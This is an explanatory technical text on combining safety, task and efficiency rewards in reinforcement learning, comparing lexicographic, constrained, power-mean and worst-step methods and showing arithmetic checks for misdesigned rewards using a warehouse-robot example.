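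The size of the improvement is uncertain. Two evaluations of the same final agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average scores of 30.8 and 23.1 per cent, and Verma could not explain the difference. The agent scored highest in its family in both evaluations, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores.

### Tasks the agent never solves

A gate gives no reward until the agent succeeds at the main task, so a model that almost never solves a problem learns neither to solve it nor to answer briefly. Designers usually want this for an optional bonus. Verma warns that on very hard tasks the gate can leave the agent with almost nothing to learn from, and suggests training on worked examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier problems.

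The problem is more serious when success depends on the auxiliary behaviour. Suppose a grader can read an answer only if the model puts it in a box. If the format reward also requires a correct grade, a model that never uses the box gets neither reward, even for correct answers, and never learns to use it. The designer should reward use of the box from the start, even when the answer is wrong.

Verma therefore divides the rewards for a web-browsing agent into three groups. Rewards and penalties for valid tool calls, safety and repeated actions always apply. Rewards for progress apply when a separate check confirms the progress, for instance that a form contains the correct values and not just that the agent clicked on it. Rewards for efficiency apply only after the agent has finished the task or made confirmed progress.

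### When the lesser signal is a safety requirement

Safety penalties belong with the reward terms that apply whether or not the main task succeeds. If a designer treats delivery as a robot's main task and applies the spill penalty only when the robot delivers, a robot that has no chance of delivering its parcels can drive through every spill without penalty. If the penalty is also larger than the reward for delivery, a robot that has already crossed a spill gets a higher total reward by not delivering.

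Designers can also reverse the condition and make safety a requirement for any other reward. An early large-scale example is Meta's chat model Llama 2 (Touvron and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). Meta trained one model to score responses for helpfulness and another for safety, both between 0 and 1. If the prompt came from a set designed to provoke unsafe answers, or if the safety score was below 0.15, the reward was based on the safety score alone. Otherwise, it was based on the helpfulness score alone.

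This is a threshold priority applied to single responses. Unlike a gate that gives every failure a reward of 0, it gives unsafe responses more reward the safer they are, so the model can still learn to make them safer. But a response below the threshold can get more reward than one above it. For example, a response with a safety score of 0.14 gets 0.14, while one with a safety score of 0.20 and a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets 0.05. A designer can prevent this by adding 0.15 to every helpfulness score.

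## Ranking, constraining and non-linear combining instead of adding

Llama 2's rule computes two scores for each response and uses only one of them. Similarly, an agent that takes many actions in a row can learn a separate value for each signal, then apply the order of priority when it chooses an action or adjusts its policy.

### Ranking actions one signal at a time

In the simpler of two algorithms by Skalse and colleagues, the agent keeps a table of $Q$ values for each signal. To choose an action, it goes through the signals in order of priority:

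1. Start with every action available in the current state.
2. Keep the actions whose safety value is within a small tolerance $\tau$ of the best.
3. Among those, keep the actions whose task value is within $\tau$ of the best that remains, and continue down the list.
4. Pick at random from the actions that are left.

The learning rule needs a matching change. For signal $i$, the agent moves its estimate towards

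$$r_i+\gamma_i\max_{a'\in\Delta_i(s')}Q_i(s',a'),$$

where $\Delta_i(s')$ contains only the actions that the higher-priority signals still allow in the next state. This prevents the illusion of control that sent the robot down the ramp. The crossing at the bottom now fails the safety filter, so the ramp is worth 0 in parcels and the robot stays on the main floor.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the policy converges to one that is optimal under strict priority. The proof requires finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. It also requires $\tau$ to be positive but smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions in a state. This presumably means the smallest non-zero difference, because the literal condition rules out exact ties, and without ties the lower-priority signals would never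 matter.

Designers rarely know that difference before training, so they may set $\tau$ too low or too high. With $\tau=0$, two dry routes with estimated safety values of $-0.0003$ and $-0.0004$ count as different, so noise determines the route and the parcel signal has no effect. With $\tau=0.01$, the robot accepts an extra 1 per cent chance of a spill at every decision. As with any slack applied to each action, the losses add up, to at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ on each of the top two signals. The third and lower signals have no such bound, because an extra action that passes the upper filters can have any value on them.

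Skalse and colleagues suggest making the tolerance a proportion of the best value when the scale of a reward is unknown. This doesn't work for the warehouse robot's safety signal, because its best value is 0 and the tolerance would therefore also be 0.

### Thresholds and the agent that never arrives

Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning replaces the tolerance with a fixed threshold. An action is acceptable if its value on the higher-priority signal reaches the threshold, and the agent uses the lower-priority signals to choose among the acceptable actions. If no action reaches the threshold, the agent takes the one that comes closest.

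Tercan and Prabhu found that this fails on a common type of task, in which the most important signal rewards only reaching a goal and a less important signal depends on the route. Their example is a small maze with a goal and some penalised tiles. Suppose the goal is worth 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the threshold is also 1. Only the step into the goal reaches the threshold. Everywhere else the agent maximises the first signal alone, so it takes the shortest path and ignores the penalties.

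Without discounting, the agent has the opposite problem. Every action has a value of 1, because the agent could still reach the goal afterwards. Its choice of action therefore depends only on the lesser signal, and it can avoid the penalised tiles by staying where it is forever.

A threshold between these extremes doesn't help. At a threshold of 0.9, standing still ten steps from the goal has a value of $0.99^{10}=0.904$, so it is acceptable. Nothing has changed on the next step, so standing still is acceptable again. The value is correct only if the agent sets off for the goal on the following step, but it never does.

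Slack has the same problem. For an agent $d$ steps from the goal, a step towards it has value $\gamma^{d-1}$, standing still has value $\gamma^{d}$, and a step away has value $\gamma^{d+1}$. A detour may require a step away, but any slack wide enough to allow that step also allows the agent to stand still forever.

Thresholds on $Q$ also fail when the agent receives some of the important reward before the end of the episode, as earlier work by Vamplew showed. A $Q$ value covers only future rewards. If a threshold of $-1$ is meant to let a robot cross one spill per episode, a robot that has just crossed one can cross another and still meet the threshold.

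Tercan and Prabhu avoid both problems by adjusting the policy directly. They estimate each signal's gradient, the direction of change in the policy's parameters that raises that signal's return fastest. The algorithm follows the gradient of the most important signal that is still below its threshold. If that direction would harm a more important signal, the algorithm turns it to within $90°-\Delta$ of that signal's gradient. At exactly 90°, an infinitely small step would leave the more important signal unchanged, but a step of finite size can lower it, so the algorithm includes the margin $\Delta$ to guard against this.

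For smooth, concave objectives and small enough steps, the more important signals provably never get worse. The method was less reliable in experiments. In a maze where the main signal penalised bad tiles, 7 of 10 training runs found a policy that succeeded in 90 per cent of episodes. When the main signal rewarded reaching the goal, only 4 of 10 did. On another benchmark, with six signals, the method found the intended policy only with a suitable $\Delta$. Thresholded Q-learning and projection with $\Delta=0$ both failed.

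### Forbidding actions that are not nearly optimal

A robot arm can choose from infinitely many movements, so it can't filter a list of actions. Rietz and colleagues developed *prioritised soft Q-decomposition* (PSQD) for such cases. For each signal except the last, they define the actions that are close enough to the best:

$$c_i(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\max_{a'}Q_i(s,a')-Q_i(s,a)\le\varepsilon_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

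The actions with $c_i=1$ form what they call the *action indifference space* of signal $i$. With $n$ signals, the agent's overall value for an action is

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\ln c_i(s,a)+Q_n(s,a).$$

Since $\ln 1=0$ and $\ln 0$ is treated as $-\infty$, any action that a higher-priority signal rules out has a value of $-\infty$, and the last signal alone ranks the remaining actions. The policy picks actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, so it never picks one that has been ruled out.

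With three or more signals, the maximum in the first formula should cover only the actions that higher-priority signals still allow. As printed, it covers all actions, so if safety allowed only dry routes and the parcel signal allowed only wet ones, no action would be left.

The agent learns the signals in order. It first learns to avoid hazards with no restriction on its actions, then learns the task using only the actions that remain, and so on. At every stage, an entropy bonus encourages it to find many nearly optimal actions instead of settling on one, which leaves more actions available for the later signals.

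Rietz and colleagues describe this as reducing a lexicographic problem to a single reward. Their reward can be minus infinity, which is not an ordinary number, so this doesn't contradict the claim that no single number can represent a strict order. The designer also can't write the reward down in advance, because it depends on values that the agent has yet to learn.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach the top of a two-dimensional area without touching an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. Rietz and colleagues trained the two skills separately and combined them with the formula. Without further training, the agent never hit the obstacle, but it sometimes got stuck inside the U, because its navigation values were correct only if it could drive straight through. After they retrained those values on data recorded earlier, the agent learned to drive out and around, and matched a path-planning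 algorithm.

They also compared PSQD with five alternatives, including sums of the two values. All the agents that started with a trained obstacle-avoidance skill were nearly optimal at it, but only PSQD still had no collisions while learning to navigate. It earned less navigation reward than some of the alternatives because they took a short cut through the obstacle. One alternative used the same list of forbidden actions but subtracted a finite penalty for taking them, and it lost some of its obstacle-avoidance skill. In a test on a simulated robot arm with nine action dimensions, adding the two values also sent the arm through a forbidden region that PSQD avoided.

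The method enforces slack at each step, so small losses can still add up over an episode. It also depends on accurate safety values, because it doesn't forbid an unsafe action if the agent overestimates that action's safety. The designer must set each $\varepsilon_i$ by hand, in units of $Q$. Rietz and colleagues suggest looking at the values in a few key states and choosing an $\varepsilon_i$ that excludes unwanted actions there.

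### Constraints and a weight that adjusts itself

Sometimes the designer can say how much harm is acceptable. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds one or more cost signals, each with a limit $d$, and the agent looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi J_{\text{task}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\text{cost}}(\pi)\le d.$$

A common method trains the agent on the task reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. The number $\lambda$, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, is a safety weight that the algorithm adjusts after each round of training:

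$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,[J_{\text{cost}}-d]\big).$$

It rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent stays below it, at a speed set by $\eta$.

Suppose the warehouse robot has 15 parcels behind the spill, with a cost of 1 per crossing and a limit of 0.01 crossings per episode. $\lambda$ starts at 0, $\eta$ is 0.1, and the robot switches to the best policy after every update. It crosses in every episode while $\lambda$ is below 1.5, and each update adds 0.099 to $\lambda$. After 16 updates $\lambda$ reaches 1.584 and the robot stops crossing. With 150 parcels, it stops after 152 updates. The designer doesn't need to know how many parcels there are, whereas choosing a fixed weight would require an upper bound on that number.

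The robot has accidents while it learns this. If each round has 100 episodes, it crosses 1,600 times before it stops in the small warehouse and 15,200 times in the large one. A higher starting value of $\lambda$ prevents most of these crossings, but has the drawbacks of any large penalty. The lexicographic algorithms can also allow accidents during learning. Skalse and colleagues state that theirs lead to a safe final policy but don't guarantee safety during training.

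The final policy needs checking too. Once the robot has stopped crossing, $\lambda$ falls by 0.001 per round until it is below 1.5. The robot then crosses for a round, and $\lambda$ jumps back up. In the long run the robot crosses in about one round in a hundred, which is the permitted rate, but in that round it crosses every time. A designer who saves the policy during that round gets a robot that always drives through the spill. Real policies change more gradually, which makes these swings smaller, but a designer can still learn little about any one saved policy from an average over training.

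A cost limit enforces threshold priority, not a strict order, because the agent gains nothing by reducing the cost below the limit. If crossing increases the task reward, a robot that is allowed 0.01 crossings per episode will use the whole allowance, even if it could easily avoid crossing. A limit of 0 removes the allowance but may be impossible to meet. If noisy motors make occasional crossings unavoidable, the cost never falls to the limit and $\lambda$ keeps rising until the task reward hardly affects training.

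Constraints also have no order of priority. Tercan and Prabhu note that this doesn't matter if the agent can satisfy all of them at once. If it can't, the designer can impose the most important constraint alone, add the next, and continue until no policy satisfies the whole set. With many signals, this may mean solving almost as many constrained problems as there are signals.

#### Measuring the limit instead of choosing it

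The second algorithm by Skalse and colleagues uses multipliers to enforce a strict order. It first trains the policy on the safety objective $K_1$ until $K_1$ settles at a level $k_1$. It then improves the task objective $K_2$ while requiring $K_1$ to stay at or above $k_1-\tau$, where the tolerance $\tau$ shrinks over time. It would optimize a third signal under two such constraints, and so on.

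In practice, the algorithm trains on all the signals at once but learns more slowly from those with lower priority. Each update is a weighted sum of the signals' gradients, so the algorithm fits easily into standard training code. Unlike a fixed weighted sum, the algorithm raises the weight on safety whenever the safety objective drops below the level it had reached.

The level $k_1$ is the best that training found, which may not be the best possible. Skalse and colleagues prove that the method inherits the guarantees of the learning algorithm it builds on. If that algorithm finds only a local optimum for a single reward, the constraint may preserve only a mediocre level of safety.

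They compared both of their algorithms with three constrained methods in three simulated environments, running each method ten times:

- In a cart-and-pole task with a safe region, their algorithms all learned fairly safe policies. The value-based version earned the most reward of the safe methods, while the policy-gradient versions reduced cost further and earned less.
- In a large grid with unsafe squares, where a random move replaced the agent's action 10 per cent of the time, the value-based version was the safest method but earned no reward at all. The policy-gradient versions earned the most, with safety similar to that of two constrained methods.
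- At a road junction with dense traffic, every method collided about as often as an agent acting at random, yet they still learned to collect more reward.

The grid result is what one would expect from a very strict order when moves are partly random. Skalse and colleagues describe their algorithms as failing gracefully at the junction, because the algorithms improved the second signal when the first was too hard. This is worrying when the first signal is for safety, because the car drove on to its destination without having learned to avoid collisions.

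### Means that favour the weakest signal

Some designers prefer to keep a single score but replace the sum with a formula that gives more weight to whichever signal is doing worst. El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso, in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, scale each signal to a *fulfilment* $f$ between 0 (complete failure) and 1 (complete success), then combine them with a power mean:

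$$\mu_p(f_1,\dots,f_n)=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The table compares a lopsided policy with a balanced one for several values of $p$.

| $p$ | Name | Safety 0.2, task 1 | Both 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0 (as a limit) | Geometric mean | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| −2 | – | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| towards −∞ | Minimum | 0.20 | 0.50 |

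Only the average favors the lopsided policy. A power mean with $p\le 0$ also selects the balanced policy that no convex weighting could select, since it scores that policy 0.45 and the careful and fast policies 0. The minimum favors balance most strongly, but it does not reward improvement in anything except the weakest signal, so it failed when one language-model reward was unattainable.

A high power mean guarantees a certain level on every signal. For a given output $y$, the weakest signal is lowest when all the others are perfect. Setting $n-1$ of the signals to 1 and solving for the last one gives

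$$\min_i f_i\ \ge\ \big(n(y^p-1)+1\big)^{1/p}.$$

With two signals, $p=-2$ and an output of 0.9, the guarantee is $(2\times1.2346-1)^{-1/2}$, or about 0.825. El Mabsout and colleagues give 0.38 for this example, but that is the guarantee for an output of 0.5.

With two signals and an output of 0.9, the ordinary average already guarantees at least 0.8 on each signal, and the power mean guarantees little more. The difference is larger when the output is lower or there are more signals. With two signals and an output of 0.5, the average allows one signal to be 0. With ten signals and an output of 0.9, the average still allows a signal to be 0, while the power mean guarantees 0.55 on each.

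#### Adding a priority

A power mean treats all signals alike, so it has no order of priority. *Fulfillment Priority Logic* (FPL) builds a small language around it. A designer can join signals with "and", "or" and "not", and can lower a signal's priority with an offset $\delta$. For a positive offset, the signal's fulfilment $f$ becomes

$$\frac{f+\delta}{1+\delta}.$$

With $\delta=0.5$, a battery signal of 0 counts as one third, so the agent gains more by first improving a signal with no offset. For a simulated moon lander, El Mabsout and colleagues used no offset for being near the landing pad, an offset of 0.1 for precise position, leg contact and landing, and an offset of 0.5 for fuel.

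They call this a form of lexicographic ordering, but it is much weaker than strict priority. Suppose a designer combines safety and battery use with a geometric mean and gives battery use an offset of 0.5. Raising the battery signal from 0 to 1 triples its contribution, so the agent will accept that gain even if safety falls to just over a third of its previous level. With the largest allowed offset, $\delta=1$, it will accept a fall to just over half.

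FPL applies its formulas to long-run values, not to the reward at each step. The fulfilment value of a signal is $(1-\gamma)Q$, an average over time that gives more weight to early steps. This lets the agent neglect one signal briefly to do better overall, but it also hides short disasters. At $\gamma=0.99$, a robot that spends its first 19 steps in a spill and then stays dry forever has a safety fulfilment of about 0.826, which satisfies the guarantee of 0.825.

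Errors in the estimated values also matter, because if the agent overestimates its safety, the formula puts more emphasis on the other signals. El Mabsout and colleagues therefore also trained the estimates to match the returns the agent actually obtained. In a test on a simulated hopping robot, this reduced the average error from 0.627 to 0.146.

Their training algorithm reached the target score on the moon lander in 20,000 steps, compared with 36,000 for the next-best method. On the hopping robot, it scored 2,289 after 48,000 steps with FPL and 750 without. Agents trained without FPL often earned about 1,000 by standing still. These results show that the formulas can speed up learning and prevent one kind of failure, but the tests measured the environments' original rewards, not whether the agent kept its priorities. El Mabsout and colleagues also report that other methods perform better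 if training continues for long enough.

### Safety, then target, then comfort

The gates described earlier had two levels. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *HPRS*, extend the idea to three classes of requirement: safety, a target to reach, and comfort. The reward for the target depends on safety, and the reward for comfort depends on both safety and the target. With one requirement of each class, scored between 0 and 1, the simplest such formula is

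$$S+S\,T+S\,T\,C.$$

If the safety, target and comfort scores are all yes-or-no, an unsafe state gets a total of 0, a safe state gets 1, a safe state that also meets the target gets 2, and a state that satisfies all three gets 3. Graded scores weaken this order, because a state with a safety score of $S=0.4$ and full marks for target and comfort gets 1.2, more than a perfectly safe state that makes no progress.

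One example is a racing car with seven requirements. It must not hit the walls, and it should complete a lap in limited time. The other five concern comfort: staying in the centre of the track, keeping above a minimum speed, keeping below a maximum speed, steering gently, and sending smooth commands to the motors. The comfort requirements can conflict with the first two. A car that never drops below the minimum speed and never steers sharply will hit the wall on a tight bend, so avoiding the wall has to take priority over comfort there.

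HPRS uses the combined score as a potential, in the sense of Ng and colleagues, and adds a shaping reward based on it to a sparse reward for satisfying the task. The shaping reward gives the agent useful feedback at every step. Like any potential-based shaping, it leaves the best policy unchanged, so it can't create a priority that the sparse reward lacks.

Berducci and colleagues report that their method learned faster than earlier methods in eight simulated robotics tasks and scored better on a measure based on the priority order of the classes. Agents used comfort requirements that agreed with safety and the target, and ignored those that conflicted with them. The policies also worked on small physical racing cars.

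### Scoring the worst step

All the methods so far, apart from some gates, add up each signal over time. For a hazard that must never occur, the designer can use the worst step instead. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, show how to train agents on many such alternatives to the sum. The key is that an agent can calculate them one reward at a time. For the discounted minimum, the value of a state is

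$$V(s)=\min\big(r,\ \gamma V(s')\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward on the next step and $s'$ the state that follows.

Discounting can favor short episodes when the agent maximizes the discounted minimum. If every safe step earns 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted minimum of an entirely safe episode is 1 after one step but 0.37 after 100, so the agent would do best to end the episode at once. Using 0 for safe steps and negative numbers for harm avoids this, although later harm then counts for less.

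When rewards are random, the expected minimum reward can differ from the minimum of the expected rewards. Suppose a robot takes ten steps, each with a 10 per cent risk of a slip that costs 1. The expected reward on every step is $-0.1$, so the minimum of the expected rewards is $-0.1$. But the robot slips at least once in 65 per cent of episodes, so the expected minimum is $-0.65$. Tang and colleagues point out that an early method for maximising the best reward wrongly treated the expected maximum and the maximum of the expected rewards as equal.

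Worst-step scoring, like a gate on the whole episode, gives a robot that has already spilled something no reason to avoid spilling again. It suits a hazard that ruins the whole episode the first time it happens, but not wear or pollution, which accumulate.

#### Reaching a goal and staying safe afterwards

Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, combine the worst step for safety with the best step for the task. Let $g(s)$ be positive only in the goal and $q(s)$ positive only outside the hazard. The score of an episode is

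$$\min\Big\{\max_t g(s_t),\ \min_t q(s_t)\Big\},$$

which is positive exactly when the agent reaches the goal at some point and never enters the hazard. No number of parcels can make up for a crossing, and the designer has no multiplier to tune.

The best action can depend on what has already happened. An agent may need to pass close to a minor hazard to reach the goal, but should keep away from the hazard once it has reached the goal. Sharpless and colleagues therefore add two numbers to the state, the best $g$ and the worst $q$ so far, and prove that no further memory would help.

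The agent learns in two stages. It first learns $V_A(s)$, the best safety score it can maintain for ever from state $s$. It then learns to reach the goal using $\min\{g(s),V_A(s)\}$ in place of $g(s)$, so arriving counts only if the agent can stay safe afterwards. A depot whose only exit leads through a spill would still count if the robot could stay parked there, but a simulated aircraft must enter its target airspace in a way that lets it fly on without crashing.

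The theory assumes that the environment is deterministic. Sharpless and colleagues report that their algorithm, with little or no tuning, was more successful, safer and faster in simulated control tasks than methods based on Lagrange multipliers.

This score does not put safety first when the agent can't satisfy both requirements. Suppose $g$ and $q$ measure distances in metres. A robot scores $-2$ if it stays out of the hazard but stops 2 metres short of the goal, and $-0.5$ if it drives half a metre into the hazard and reaches the goal, so it prefers the second outcome. A designer who wants safety to take priority in such cases has to rank the two parts instead of taking their minimum.

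### What each method needs, guarantees and costs

The guarantees in the table hold under the conditions given above, which often include accurate values or complete training.

| Method | Needs | Guarantees | Costs and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking $Q$ values | A value table per signal and a small tolerance | Strict priority in finite problems | Noise or tiny risks can decide everything; unsafe while learning |
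| Thresholded Q-learning | A threshold for each signal but the last | None in general | The agent may never reach its goal, or may exceed an allowance it has already used |
| Gradient projection | Thresholds and a safety margin $\Delta$ | Threshold priority: higher signals don't decline, for concave objectives and small steps | Many training runs fail |
| PSQD | Accurate $Q$ values and hand-set slacks | Slack at every step | Small losses add up; the agent must learn the hazard first |
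| Constraint with a multiplier | An attainable cost limit | Threshold priority on average | Accidents while learning; the agent uses the whole allowance |
| Lexicographic policy gradient | Carefully ordered learning rates | Strict priority, at least locally | May protect a poor level of safety, or pursue the task when safety is too hard to learn |
| Power means and FPL | Signals scaled from 0 to 1 | A minimum average level on every signal | Offsets give only a weak priority; short disasters disappear in the average |
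| HPRS | Requirements sorted into three classes | The same best policy as the sparse reward | The sparse reward must already contain the priorities |
| Worst-step scoring | A measure of danger at every step, and some memory | With the goal-and-hazard score, a positive result means success without any violation | Ignores repeated harm; no priority if the agent can't satisfy both parts |

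## Checking a composite reward before and during training

Every method of combining rewards requires the designer to choose some numbers, and a bad choice may not show until the agent has trained for days. The designer can catch many of these mistakes before training with simple arithmetic.

Suppose the warehouse robot works shifts of 200 steps. Collecting all five parcels in the dry aisles takes 60 steps of driving, and collecting all 15 behind the spill takes 40. The designer's priorities, in order, are never to cross the spill, to collect as many parcels as possible, and to use little battery. The draft reward, A, gives −1 for each crossing, 0.1 for each parcel and −0.01 for each step of driving.

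### Write out the exchange rates

Under reward A, collecting ten parcels offsets one crossing, and so does driving 100 fewer steps. A warehouse manager would reject either rate at a glance. The rate between parcels and battery use is also wrong, though less obviously. Each parcel in the dry aisles takes 12 steps to collect, so fetching it brings a penalty of 0.12 and a reward of only 0.1.

This check is easy to skip when the reward is a plain sum, which seems to have no weights. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, report that most of the autonomous-driving papers they reviewed simply add the terms. However, of the 28 papers they cite for ways of combining terms, slightly less than half (13) use plain sums. Another nine use sums with hand-set weights, bringing the total that use some kind of sum to 22. Five of the rest use rewards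 that switch with the situation, and one uses a lexicographic order.

The sizes of the terms in a plain sum act as weights. For example, one of the 13 plain sums, for a car crossing an intersection, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for arriving. Abouelazm and colleagues' objection that a plain sum gives safety the same weight as progress is therefore not quite right.

Exchange rates reveal mismatched units and misplaced decimal points, but not how often each reward arrives or whether the designer has left out a signal. Nine of the reviewed papers, for example, had no reward term for passenger comfort.

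### Rank a few trajectories by hand

Next, the designer describes a few possible shifts, ranks them without looking at the rewards, and then calculates their returns. The table lists four shifts from best to worst, with their undiscounted returns under reward A.

| Shift | Safety | Parcels | Battery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry round, 5 parcels | 0 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
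| Crossing for 15 parcels | −1 | 1.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Short cut through the spill, 5 parcels in 30 steps | −1 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.8 |

The totals rank the top three in reverse order. Cutting the battery penalty to 0.001 per step raises the total for the dry round to 0.44, which is better than standing still, but it also raises the total for crossing to 0.46, so crossing still ranks first.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this check to published rewards. They surveyed 19 papers, studied ten closely and could calculate the necessary returns for nine. For each of these nine, they compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the car that crashes a higher return.

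One of the seven reward functions came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gave 1 for each metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 for each unit of collision damage. On a 1-kilometre route, a car that crashed halfway received 501 and a parked car received 0.

The check works only for trajectories that someone thinks of. It also needs the full specification, because the return for staying parked can depend on the time limit. Only one of the ten papers thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, time step and termination conditions, so Knox and colleagues had to ask the other researchers for the missing details.

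### Calculate the accident rate that the reward accepts

A reward can rank a certain crash below staying parked and still accept far too much risk. For the two rewards that passed, Knox and colleagues calculated the success rate $p$ at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

The reward for crossing an intersection was one of the two. It subtracted 0.01 per step as well as 10 for a collision, so the estimated returns were −10.1 for a crash, −1 for staying parked until the time limit and 0.8 for a success. This gives

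$$p=\frac{-1-(-10.1)}{0.8-(-10.1)}=0.8349,$$

or about five successful trips for every crash. A successful trip covers about 0.02 kilometres and a crash ends one halfway, so the car drives $(5.06+0.5)\times0.02$, or about 0.11 kilometres, per collision. Any car that crashes less often than that earns more by driving than by staying parked.

The other reward, for driving through crowds, had a $p$ of 0.9617 and favoured driving at up to one collision every 1.02 kilometres. It was the strictest of the nine, yet that collision rate is 2,000 times what Knox and colleagues estimated for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17.

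These distances depend on assumed routes and speeds, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. But no reasonable change to the assumptions would close a 2,000-fold gap. By the same calculation, the intersection reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10 to be as strict as the estimate for the drunk teenager. Large penalties make learning harder, which gives designers a reason to settle for small ones.

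### Find out what the minor signals can earn alone

The designer now removes the safety signal and looks for the highest return that the remaining signals allow. With the lower battery penalty, the robot can collect all 20 parcels in 100 steps, for a return of $2.0-0.1=1.9$. The safe dry round earns 0.44, so the penalty for a crossing must exceed $1.9-0.44=1.46$. The designer raises this penalty to 3 and calls the result reward B.

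The four shifts now return 0.44, 0, −1.54 and −2.53, which matches the ranking made by hand. If the map is too large for this calculation, the designer can train a copy of the agent without the safety signal and record the copy's return. This return will be too low if the copy trains badly.

This check catches small rewards that repeat or overlap. Like the sufficient-weight formula, it needs an extra step for hazards that may or may not occur. Suppose a narrow path beside the spill also leads to the 15 parcels in 40 steps. If the robot doesn't slip, it earns 1.46 on this path, 1.02 more than on the dry round. Under reward B, it would take the path whenever the risk of slipping was below $1.02/3$, or 34 per cent.

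### Repeat the checks in a larger, riskier and longer environment

Suppose the manager will not accept a route with a 1 per cent chance of a slip, no matter how many parcels it leads to. The designer tests reward B in three harder warehouses, and it fails in all of them.

The designer repairs the reward by counting at most 20 parcels per shift and including the number collected in the robot's state. This limits the total parcel reward to 2.0, however large the warehouse. The penalty must outweigh that total even when the risk is only 1 per cent and comes 100 steps after the parcels. At a discount factor of 0.99 ($0.99^{100}\approx0.366$), the penalty must therefore exceed $2.0/(0.01\times0.366)$, or about 546. The penalty in Reward C is 600.

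| Risky option | Return under B | Return under C |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing for 60 parcels, 150 steps | $-3+6-0.15=2.85$ | $-600+2-0.15=-598.15$ |
| Narrow path, 15 parcels, 40 steps, 1% risk | $-0.03+1.5-0.04=1.43$ | $-6+1.5-0.04=-4.54$ |
| 15 parcels at once, 1% risk 100 steps later | $-0.01+1.5=1.49$ | $-2.20+1.5=-0.70$ |

The last row includes discounting and ignores battery use. The dry round returns 0.44 in the first two warehouses and about 0.35 in the last, so it has a higher return than every risky option under C and than none of them under B. In the original warehouse, C gives the four shifts returns of 0.44, 0, −598.54 and −599.53, which are still in the right order. The highest slip risk at which the robot would choose the narrow path falls from 34 per cent to $1.02/600$, or 0.17 per cent.

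Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found that rewards failed more often in a harder environment. They gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, and it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The right optimal behaviour resulted from 83 per cent of the submitted rewards when food and water were in adjacent corners, but from only 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners.

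One participant ranked the four possible states from best to worst and gave 1 for each step when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 when it was only hungry, −0.35 when it was only thirsty and −1 when it was both. The best policy under this reward was to stay at the water and keep drinking, which earned 0.3 a step but left the agent hungry. About 83 per cent of the participants judged states one at a time like this, while only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up.

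Harder environments still reveal only the problems someone builds into them. Reward C would fail if the 1 per cent risk came 200 steps after the parcels, because the penalty would then count for only about 0.8.

### What the 92 per cent figure measures

Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 expert reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92 per cent said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. The figure is widely repeated as the share of experts who design rewards this way. El Mabsout and colleagues cite it without the sample size and add that the practice leads to overfitted and inadequate rewards. The survey recorded only what practitioners said about their method, and the evidence about reward quality comes from the separate study with 30 participants and from computer experiments.

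In that study, 22 participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had earlier tried a reward that did much better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues regard this as overfitting to the participant's own algorithm and settings.

The experiments trained agents on 5,196 rewards in the same kind of grid. The rewards' rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, on a scale from −1 to 1. This result comes from a single small grid, but it is a good reason not to assume that a reward tuned in one training set-up will work in another.

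Knox and colleagues accept changing a reward after watching an agent if the designers have learned something new about what they want, or if they are adjusting a separate guidance reward. They object to repeatedly changing the statement of the task until one algorithm happens to behave well. In practice, few people separate the task from the guidance. At least 13 of the 19 driving papers used guidance rewards, such as a reward for staying in the middle of the lane, and none of the eight that Knox and colleagues examined closely described the guidance separately from the real objective.

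### Log every signal separately

Reward C passed the check by hand calculation, but the robot may still fail to learn from it. If the robot slips a few times early in training and loses 600 each time, it may learn to stand still. The log would then show no crossings, no parcels and a return of 0. The designer has already calculated that a safe robot can earn 0.44, so the fault lies in the training.

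Knox and colleagues discuss this objection to strict penalties. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Suppose the designer trains the robot in simulation with a penalty of 3 and later raises it to 600, in the warehouse where the narrow path carries a 1 per cent risk. The log might look like this:

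| Stage | Penalty | Slips per 100 shifts | Parcels per shift | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0.44 |
| Later | 3 | 1 | 15 | 1.43 |
| Penalty raised | 600 | 1 | 15 | −4.54 |
| End | 600 | 0 | 5 | 0.44 |

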